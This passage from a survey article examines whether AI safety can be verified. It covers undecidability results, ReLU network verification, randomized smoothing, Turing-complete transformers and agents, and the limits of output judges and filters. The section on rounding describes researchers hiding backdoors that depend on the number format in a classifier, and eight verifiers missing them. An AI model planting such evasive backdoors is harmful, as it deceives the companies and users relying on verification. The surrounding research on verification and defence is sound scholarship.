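Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows many individual guarantees to be proved for all finite sizes. For example, one short proof shows that every finite queue has a last person, however long the queue is. A particular safety property may have a similar proof, even though no program can list all the sentences that are true at every finite size.

Gumbau Mezquita also extends Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next rewriting will turn it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a certificate of safety can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, but this does not follow. Suppose that "safe" means "always gives an answer", and that each rewriting turns the answer 0 into 1, the answer 1 into 0, and any other answer into an endless loop. This rule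 meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns a program that always answers 5 from safe to unsafe. But a program that starts by answering 0 to everything will alternate forever between that and answering 1 to everything, and it is easy to prove that every version is safe.

### Building from parts with proofs

The preprint presents its argument partly as a reply to Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Melo et al. accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They conclude that developers should instead build systems from a few components, each proven to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways proven to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

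An ordinary neural network with a finite number of layers, for example, always halts. Each layer performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it finishes, and running a finite number of such layers one after another also finishes. This proof covers networks of every finite size, so there is no need to examine each one.

Harmlessness is harder to preserve because harmless functions can combine into a harmful program, as the keylogger's three functions do. Melo and colleagues propose a different method for such properties. They assume a judge, a program that always finishes and decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the model always halts and every input has at least one acceptable output, the developers can run the judge on each of the model's outputs and replace any it rejects with an acceptable one. The system then never gives an output that the judge would reject,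 and proving this doesn't require understanding the model.

The guarantee depends on the judge, and Melo and his co-authors say that the main practical difficulty is defining one that captures what people want. If the outputs are programs and the policy concerns what they compute, Rice's theorem shows that no judge can be exact, so a safe one has to reject some harmless programs. A judge that examines each reply on its own misses requests that a user has split into pieces. Replacing outputs also makes the system slower and possibly less accurate. Still, the construction gives a secure system for any policy that a judge can enforce one reply at a time, as long as the threat model rules out tampering with the judge.

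### The reading each proof supports

The proofs support different readings of "perfect security is unattainable".

| Argument | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | No secure and useful filter exists, if a useful filter must pass every harmless program | Filters that may block some harmless programs |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on "yes" and "no" answers | No secure system exists among those that can work out the prohibited text, follow any instruction and check answers one at a time | Systems that restrict prompts as well as answers |
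| Alfonseca and colleagues | No general method predicts which programs will do harm | A particular machine, a limit on memory, or a guard that acts while the machine runs |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | No accurate verifier recognises every safe program, even among those its users can prove safe | Security itself, because the verifier can abstain |
| Gumbau Mezquita, on finite structures | No general method proves every guarantee that holds for all finite sizes | A single bounded system, or a single guarantee with a proof of its own |

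Melo et al.'s method counts against the claim that no secure system exists. It doesn't show how useful a secure system can be, because that depends on the judge.

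## Deciding whether a fixed network is robust

The programs in the undecidability proofs can run for any length of time, but most image classifiers are feedforward networks, which pass the input once through a fixed number of layers and always halt. For the most common kind, an algorithm can always decide whether the network is robust on a given input. But the algorithm may take far too long, and its answer applies to a mathematical description of the network, which can differ from the software a company runs.

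### A finite set of linear cases

Many networks pass each weighted sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive if not. Once we know which ReLUs are active, we can replace each active one with its input and each inactive one with 0. The network then becomes a linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

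Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5

It classifies x as "positive" if f(x) exceeds 0 and "negative" otherwise. At x = 2, f(x) is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the classification is "positive". If an attacker may change x by up to 0.4, x can be any number from 1.6 to 2.4. Both ReLUs are active throughout this range, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) + 0.5 = 2.5 − x. The lowest value is 0.1, at x = 2.4, so the classification never changes and the network is robust to changes of this size. If the attacker may change x by up to 0.6, the network is not robust, because f(x) is −0.1 at x = 2.6.

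A linear formula takes its lowest value over a range at one of the ends, so checking 1.6 and 2.4 is enough to cover the infinitely many numbers between them. A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2^*n* patterns of active and inactive units. For each pattern, an algorithm can check whether some permitted input produces both that pattern and a wrong answer. If the limits on permitted changes are linear inequalities, such as a maximum change to each pixel, this check is a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly. The network is robust if no such input exists for any pattern. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses this argument, and an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers every activation function made of straight pieces.

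Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes the same point using logic. A formula about the addition of real numbers can describe the whole network, and its length is proportional to the network's size. The weights are constants, so the formula never multiplies two unknowns, and it belongs to a decidable theory. A verifier for these networks can therefore be sound, complete and certain to finish, which is impossible for arbitrary programs. Incompleteness does not affect this theory either, so every such network has either an adversarial example within the permitted changes or a proof that there is none.

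Wurm also considers networks whose weights are uncertain, for example because radiation or an attacker may flip bits in memory. Each unit then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value. The problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even for networks without ReLUs. That is probably much harder than the problem with known weights, but Tarski's algorithm can still decide it.

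### The cost of checking every pattern

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking every pattern by searching for a violation while temporarily ignoring what some ReLUs should output. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when it has to. Among other properties, Katz and his co-authors proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

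No known method for deciding robustness is fast for every network. Katz and his co-authors argued that the problem is NP-complete because a network can compute a logical formula. Suppose we have a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. We can build a network that takes one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and outputs the number of satisfied conditions. An algorithm that could quickly find an input with the maximum output would also quickly solve this logical problem, which is NP-complete.

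Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in the proof. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so the construction has to exclude values such as 0.3, which are neither true nor false. The part of the network meant to exclude them let through every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute and which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, the time needed to solve the problem grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

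Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is to find an adversarial example. Anyone can check a proposed example by running the network. There may be no similarly short way to show that a network is robust. Marro and Lombardi (2023) note in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a network is robust is coNP-complete. As far as anyone knows, this also takes exponential time in the worst case.

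Their main theorem is that finding weights that make a network robust is harder than checking whether a fixed network is robust, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. The designer must find weights for which no permitted change alters the answer, and checking a candidate set of weights is already a coNP-complete problem. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm could find such weights, even with a device that solved any NP-complete problem instantly. The theorem assumes that the problem can restrict which weights the designer may use. Without any restriction, the designer could make the network robust by setting all the weights to zero, so that it gave every input the same answer.

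Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. That may be true, but their proofs use specially constructed networks and concern only the worst case, so they don't show how hard it is to defend the networks people train. However, Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under another standard conjecture, slightly randomising every weight does not make complete verification fast on average.

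The asymmetry also reverses if the defender checks inputs as they arrive. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags it if a change of at most ε would alter the answer. An attacker limited to changes of at most ε cannot evade this check, because the altered input is within ε of the original, which has a different answer. Running the check is NP-hard, while fooling it with larger changes is as hard as finding robust weights. The check sometimes raises false alarms, because it also flags genuine inputs within ε of a boundary between two classes.

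Exact attacks are slow, so Marro and Lombardi tested whether ordinary ones could replace them. On small networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, they ran seven attacks on each input and kept the smallest change that fooled the network. That change was on average 2.04% to 4.65% larger than the true minimum. It is a useful estimate but not a certificate, because all seven attacks may have missed a smaller change.

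### Exponential functions and an open problem

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid function, e^z / (e^z + 1), rises from 0 to 1 in a curve with no straight pieces, so the method of linear cases doesn't work. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected networks of this kind with a question that Tarski posed in the 1950s. He had shown that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, and he asked whether it remains decidable when the exponential function is added. The question is still open, but Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the larger theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

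If Tarski's theory is decidable, then so is the verification of sigmoid networks, because a formula with exponentials can describe them. Isac and colleagues also proved the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). A verification question about these networks can express the natural logarithm. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x), where ⁻¹ denotes an inverse function. Since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, the question can also express the product of two unknowns. A verifier for all such networks would therefore settle Tarski's problem.

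The proof of the converse needs NLReLU, so verification of ordinary sigmoid networks might be decidable even if Tarski's theory is not. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, also uses exponentials. At the end of a classifier, a verifier can leave softmax out and work with the scores, because the highest score always gets the highest probability. Language models also use softmax in their inner layers, where a verifier cannot simply leave it out.

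All this applies to exact real numbers, which computers do not use. If a computer stores each input in 32 bits, there are finitely many possible inputs, and an algorithm can in principle check them all. Wurm cites a result that verification in such fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for requirements about individual bits, so it is decidable but at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Another option is to keep the real numbers and allow a small error in the output. Isac and his co-authors report that this version is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. Allowing the error therefore avoids the open problem, but verification is still computationally hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this hardness result, still with a small error allowed, to every common smooth activation function.

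### Bounding the output

Verifiers save time by calculating limits on a network's output without working out every pattern. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. In the example with x between 1.6 and 2.4, ReLU(x) lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The term −2 ReLU(x − 1) therefore lies between −2.8 and −1.2. Adding these limits and the constant 0.5 gives a range for f(x) of −0.7 to 1.7. This range includes negative numbers, so the method cannot prove that the network is robust, although it is, because the true range is 0.1 to 0.9. The calculated lower limit is too low because it combines the lowest value of the first ReLU, at x = 1.6, with the highest value of the second, at x = 2.4, and x cannot be both at once.

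This verifier is sound but not complete. It succeeds here if we divide the range into smaller ones. On the part from 1.6 to 2.0, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.1, which is enough. The upper half needs further splitting, at 2.2, 2.3 and 2.35. All five parts then have lower limits above 0, which proves that the network is robust. This method is called branch and bound. A complete verifier for ReLU networks can split the range of inputs in this way or split individual ReLUs into active and inactive cases.

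Tighter limits reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation keeps a formula in x at each step instead of two numbers. If a ReLU is certainly active, the method replaces it with its input, so in the example it finds 2.5 − x immediately. If the ReLU could be either active or inactive, the method encloses it between straight lines. Suppose x lies between 0.8 and 1.6. The input to the second ReLU then lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and its output is never above the line 0.75(x − 0.8). This gives f(x) ≥ x − 1.5(x − 0.8) + 0.5 = 1.7 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.9, the true minimum. The simple method gives only 0.1. In a network with many layers, the errors from these approximations can add up until the limits are too loose to prove anything.

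Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The tools had at most six hours for each of the 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

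The benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, while the extended track had one based on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. The number of weights doesn't reliably predict difficulty, because a property that lets the attacker change only a few pixels may leave most ReLUs fixed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the remaining choice between complete verifiers, which need exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete ones, which can run in polynomial time but will fail to prove some robust networks robust. Complete verifiers are still far from handling language models with billions of weights.

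### Certificates from random noise

Another method does not look inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and gives the most common answer. The noise changes each number in the image by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability *p*, and *p* is more than one half, no change smaller than the following distance can alter the new classifier's answer:

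R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, a normally distributed quantity falls below its average plus one standard deviation with probability of about 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1.

The formula holds because noise makes nearby inputs hard to tell apart. If an attacker moves the input by distance *d*, most noisy copies could also have come from the original input. The probability *p* falls most when the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, where it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). Here Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The result stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

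We can test the formula on the small network, which answers "positive" for every x below 2.5. With x = 2 and σ = 0.5, a noisy copy gets the answer "positive" if the noise is below 0.5, or one standard deviation, so *p* is 0.841. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the distance from 2 to the boundary. For a network with a curved boundary, the certified radius is usually smaller than the distance to the boundary.

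In practice, *p* has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose 841 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "positive". To keep the chance of overestimating *p* to at most 0.1%, we can assume only that *p* is at least about 0.80, which reduces the radius to about 0.42. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, but the chance of error comes from the defender's own random sampling. If the estimate of *p* is not too high, the certificate holds against every attack within the radius. On average, at most one in 1,000 such certificates will be wrong.

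Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The smoothed classifier gave the correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the test images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. By 2022, other researchers had raised this figure to 71% by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

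A radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. Changing every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by one 8-bit step, about as much as in the panda photograph, moves it a distance of about 1.5, three times the certified radius. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists several studies that found this trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers. The method is also slow, because it runs the network on many copies of each image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as the method's main weakness.

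A certificate shows only that the answer stays the same near a given input, and that answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an adversarial example by the certified radius within which the smoothed classifier keeps giving the same wrong answer. A certificate also covers only one input and its surroundings, so a defender needs a new one for every photograph.

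### Rounding in deployed networks

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations can affect the result. For example, the common 32-bit floating-point format cannot store 16,777,217, so a computer using it rounds 16,777,216 + 1 down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

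In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like this in a handwritten-digit classifier with roughly 4,800 ReLUs. The result of each sum depends on the computer's number format or order of operations, and certain results trigger a backdoor that changes the classifier's answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, worked normally when images were processed ten at a time but misclassified almost every image when they were processed one at a time.

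They then tested eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on the number format and the best hidden of the three that depended on the order of operations. That last backdoor did not trigger in any of the eight computing environments Szász and his co-authors tried. They argue that a sound verifier should still have found it, because another environment could trigger it.

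These attacks require someone to plant the backdoor, so they matter most for a company that uses a network from a source it does not trust. In the small example network, rounding errors of less than a millionth cannot overcome a margin of 0.1. A network without a backdoor is at risk mainly where its margin is tiny, although Szász and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the order of operations produced adversarial inputs.

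More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different computation from the one the company runs. A verifier can be sound if the computer always performs the operations in the same known order and the verifier follows that order and the computer's rounding rules. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding errors. The seL4 proof has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the hardware works as documented. The problem does not come from undecidability, since the deployed network is a finite system.

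### Formal definitions of harm

A verifier also needs a precise statement to prove. For an image, the statement might be that "panda" keeps the highest score whenever each number in the image changes by at most 0.007. People may disagree about whether 0.007 is the right limit, but the statement is unambiguous. VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, expresses such statements as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs.

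By contrast, "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando and colleagues noted. A developer could train a second network to score replies for harm and try to prove that the first network's replies always score below some limit. But the second network may have adversarial examples of its own, and a harmful reply that it scored too low would still meet the limit.

Even ordinary technical requirements can be hard to formalise. *nl2spec* (2023), which describes a tool for translating English requirements into logic, found that at least nine of its 36 test cases were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant that b must hold immediately or one step later, but the tool's translation required b to hold exactly two steps later. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also notes that a sentence does not always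 have a single formal counterpart.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied the translation of mathematical writing into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In one test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a proof to translate that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on a wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but not the proof the model was given.

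Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not confirm every step of the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

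They also prove that no algorithm can resolve all such ambiguities. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if there is such an *n*. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ = *n*, it has a solution for every *n*, so *r* does not exist. Lean may nevertheless accept a translation, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, which makes *r* equal to 1.

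Deciding in general whether r exists is harder than the halting problem. Someone who could solve the halting problem could tell whether the equation has a solution for any particular *n*, because a program that searches for one stops only if it exists. But if there is a solution for every *n*, they would have to check infinitely many cases to confirm it. Bastounis and his co-authors show that no other method works for all equations either. They add that further ambiguities of this kind can be arbitrarily high in the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems.

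A single text may still be easy to translate, such as x₁ + x₂ = *n*, and a careful translator could add the assumption "if such an *n* exists". Bastounis and colleagues would not consider this translation faithful when *n* does not exist, but readers would at least see what remains unproved.

The word "harmful" is unclear for a different reason. In the textbook example, everyone understands the definition and the only doubt is about a mathematical fact. People disagree about which replies are harmful even when they know exactly what the replies contain, so being able to solve every undecidable problem would not help them write the specification. A developer who turns a policy into a formula has to decide for himself which replies count as harmful. If he decides badly, a verifier can correctly prove that his chatbot satisfies the formula even though the chatbot gives out instructions he meant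 to prohibit.

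## Networks with unbounded memory, text or tools

An image classifier runs once on an input of fixed size, so if it is a ReLU network, an algorithm can always decide whether it is robust. A chatbot's software runs the network again for every token, and each run can use the text from earlier ones. An agent, a language model whose software carries out its commands, can also write programs and run them. With unlimited memory, such systems can compute anything a Turing machine can, so the halting problem and Rice's theorem apply to them.

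### A stack inside a number

A recurrent network feeds the outputs of its units back in as inputs, so it can run for any number of steps. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with 1,058 units can run any program. Each unit applies a function σ to a weighted sum, where σ(x) is 0 if x is negative, 1 if x is above 1, and x otherwise.

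The network has no tape, but it can use two stacks instead. A stack is a list that a program can change only at the top, by pushing a symbol on or popping one off. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the Turing machine's head, and the other holds the rest. To simulate moving the head, the network pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of 0s and 1s as a single number q, written in base 4. Each 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, and each 1 becomes the digit 3. The stack 1, 0, 0, read from the top, becomes 0.311 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 53/64. The network can then work on the stack with simple arithmetic:

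- σ(4q − 2) is the top symbol. In the example, 4q − 2 is about 1.3, so the unit outputs 1.
- 4q − 2b − 1 removes the top symbol b. Here it gives 5/16, or 0.11 in base 4, which is the stack 0, 0.
- q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 puts the symbol b on top.
- σ(4q) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 if it is not.

Using the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap in the possible values of q. If the top symbol is 0, q is below 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4, so one unit can distinguish the two cases however long the stack is. In ordinary binary, a stack with 0 on top and one with 1 on top could have almost the same value.

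Because these networks can run any program, no algorithm can decide for all of them whether a given unit ever takes the value 0. The proof needs numbers of unlimited precision. Each symbol on a stack takes two binary digits, so a stack of a million symbols needs a number with two million digits. Rounding would soon destroy the contents, because each pop multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one billionth grows to about 1 after 15 pops in a row.

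With fixed precision, the question becomes decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. A network with 1,058 units of 32 bits each therefore has at most 2^33,856 states. An algorithm can run the network until a state repeats, but this may take more than 10^10,000 steps.

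### Transformers that write notes

Modern language models are transformers. Their main component, attention, weights each position in a text and combines the information from those positions. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can work out in one run. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) points out that, under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers immediately can't even determine in every case whether two points in a diagram are connected. A transformer that first writes intermediate text (a chain of thought) can do much more.

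Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, showed how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. After copying the input, the transformer produces one output for every step of the machine:

1. The latest output contains the machine's state and the symbol under its head. A small network looks up the machine's rule for this case, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
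2. An attention layer combines all the moves so far and works out where the head is now.
3. Another attention layer finds the most recent step at which the head was in that place and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. If there is no such step, the cell is blank.

The transformer keeps a record of the whole run and uses it to reconstruct the one tape cell it needs, instead of storing the tape itself.

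The record needs precise numbers because a longer run has more positions for the network to distinguish. Pérez and his co-authors assume unlimited precision and note that their transformer is not Turing-complete without it. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer needs less precision. It simulates *t* steps with *t* tokens, and for an input of length *n* its precision grows with the logarithm of *n* + *t*, so doubling both *n* and *t* adds only a constant number of bits. They also show that if the number of tokens may grow only polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, all of which are decidable.

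The network or its context window can grow instead of the precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the network's width and depth grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps both the network and its precision fixed, but the context window must grow in proportion to the simulated machine's memory. None of these constructions gives a single network with a fixed window and fixed precision that can run every program by itself.

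### Software around a fixed model

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object to calling such results proofs of Turing-completeness, because many of the proofs use a larger or more precise model for longer inputs, whereas a company deploys one fixed model. They argue that, with a fixed model, the computational power of the whole system depends mainly on what the software does with text that doesn't fit into the context window.

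One common method is to replace older text with a summary. The system then has a fixed amount of working memory, so it can't, for example, check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical.

Another method keeps the text in a queue. The software shows the model the beginning of the queue, adds the model's next token to the end and deletes the first token. Because each new token replaces an old one, the queue never gets longer than the original input. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system has the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. If the model may sometimes add two tokens while the software deletes one, the queue can grow without limit and the system can be Turing-complete.

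Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They described a universal Turing machine as 2,027 rules for changing a queue and wrote a prompt that got the model to apply every rule correctly. The model could therefore run any program if it had an unlimited queue outside its context window.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports that even untrained language models with random weights can be part of a universal computer. Turing-completeness is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is capable or dangerous.

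No algorithm, and therefore no filter, can decide for every prompt to a universal system whether the reply will ever contain a given word. But, as with programs, a filter can check the output as it appears instead of predicting it.

### Verifying transformers that only read

Undecidability can also affect a transformer that generates no text. An encoder processes a whole text at once and classifies it, for example as "spam" or "not spam", so it always finishes. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder, whether there is any text it accepts. Classifying one text is easy, but there are infinitely many possible texts. A company faces a similar question when it wants to know whether any message with certain keywords can get past its spam filter.

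The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles and rules about which tiles may be next to or below one another. The player must fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, beginning and ending with given tiles. The triangle may have any number of rows. No algorithm can solve all such puzzles, because the rows can record a Turing machine's run, like the grid in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

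For every puzzle, Sälzer and his co-authors construct an encoder that reads the tiles row by row, as a text. Two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the text. A third compares the tile with the next one and with the one below it, which is five places later if each row has five tiles. A fourth layer combines the results, and the encoder accepts only if all the tiles fit. It therefore accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

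Limiting the length or the precision changes the answer. In the table below, NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably take more than polynomial time, which is only conjectured for NP-complete problems.

| Length of the text | Precision | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
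| Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |
| At most *n*, with difficulty measured against the number of digits in *n* | Enough for that length | NEXPTIME-complete |
| At most *n*, with difficulty measured against *n* itself | Enough for that length | NP-complete |

The last two rows describe the same search. A limit of one million takes only seven digits to write down, so a search that is manageable relative to a million may be enormous relative to seven.

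An encoder with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of cases, even when the length of its input is unlimited. If it accepts an extremely long text, it also accepts a shorter version with some passages removed. An algorithm looking for an accepted text therefore needs to search only up to a certain length.

The 2024 undecidability proof requires attention that gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas ordinary transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others extended the result to softmax in 2026, for precision that is finite but has no fixed limit.

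Bergsträßer and his co-authors also studied a simplified transformer with fixed precision, whose attention picks out one position at a time. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all can require exponential memory. They constructed transformers whose size grows only polynomially with *n* but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols. For *n* = 10, that is 2^1,024 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers would never find such a text, and no attacker could send it. This source of difficulty disappears if the threat model limits the length of a prompt.

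### Graphs of any size

A graph neural network works on points and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. Each point has a list of numbers. In every round, the network adds up the numbers of each point's neighbours and uses the sums to update the point's own numbers. After a fixed number of rounds, a graph classifier adds up the results for all points and assigns one label to the whole graph.

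Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can verify the robustness of every graph classifier if the graphs can be of any size, with enough connections per point and sufficiently expressive labels. Their proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. Each card has one word at the top and another at the bottom, and the player has to lay cards in a row, reusing them as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same text. For example, the cards a/ab and ba/a, in that order, spell "aba" on both lines. For every set of cards, Sälzer and Lange construct a network that gives a particular output only for graphs that represent a solution.

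Sälzer and Lange's result depends on the graph having no size limit. With a limit, there are only finitely many patterns of connections, and each one leads to a question about an ordinary ReLU network. They note that earlier research on the robustness of graph classifiers had always allowed only a limited number of changes to a given graph, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Networks that classify single points in a graph are easier to verify. After three rounds, a point's classification depends only on points up to three connections away. If each point has at most 10 neighbours, there are at most 1 + 10 + 90 + 810 = 911 of these. Sälzer and Lange proved that robustness is decidable for such classifiers if the number of neighbours per point is limited, even if the graph can be arbitrarily large.

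### An agent with a computer

Cui and colleagues observe that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete, regardless of what its language model can do. The system may run any program, so Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always correctly predicts what its programs will compute. Like the other results, this assumes unlimited memory.

An actual agent runs its programs on a computer with finite memory, for example 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. Running a program until it either stops or repeats a state would therefore settle whether it stops, but this could take up to 2^128,000,000,000 steps, a number with more than 38 billion digits.

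A time limit makes the question much easier. If the agent's software stops every program after an hour, we can run a program for an hour on an isolated copy of the computer and see what it does. But if the program first reads a kilobyte of data from the internet, there are more than 10^2,400 possible inputs, and the test covers only one.

### How many prompts fit into a window

The same problem arises when testing a chatbot. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens, which is about the right size for a large current model. Each place in the window can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of prompts that fill it is

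100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

or 1 followed by five million zeros. Shorter prompts add only about 0.001% to this number.

A data centre that tests a million prompts per second would need just under three hours to test every two-token prompt, about 32 years for every three-token prompt and over three million years for every four-token prompt. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe tested 10^20 prompts per second for 30 billion years, an exhaustive search would get no further than prompts of 23 tokens, about the length of a short sentence.

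The chatbot's security is decidable, but that gives its owner no reason to trust the chatbot, because a guarantee that depends on finishing this search is worthless to him.

### What a finite limit changes

Critics of the undecidability arguments are right that the halting problem, taken literally, does not make a deployed system impossible to verify. Such a system has a fixed window, fixed precision and a computer with limited memory, and an algorithm can in principle decide every precisely stated question about all systems up to a given size. Vassilev's theorem for finite windows has a similar problem, since some checkers can prove every truth of the kind it uses.

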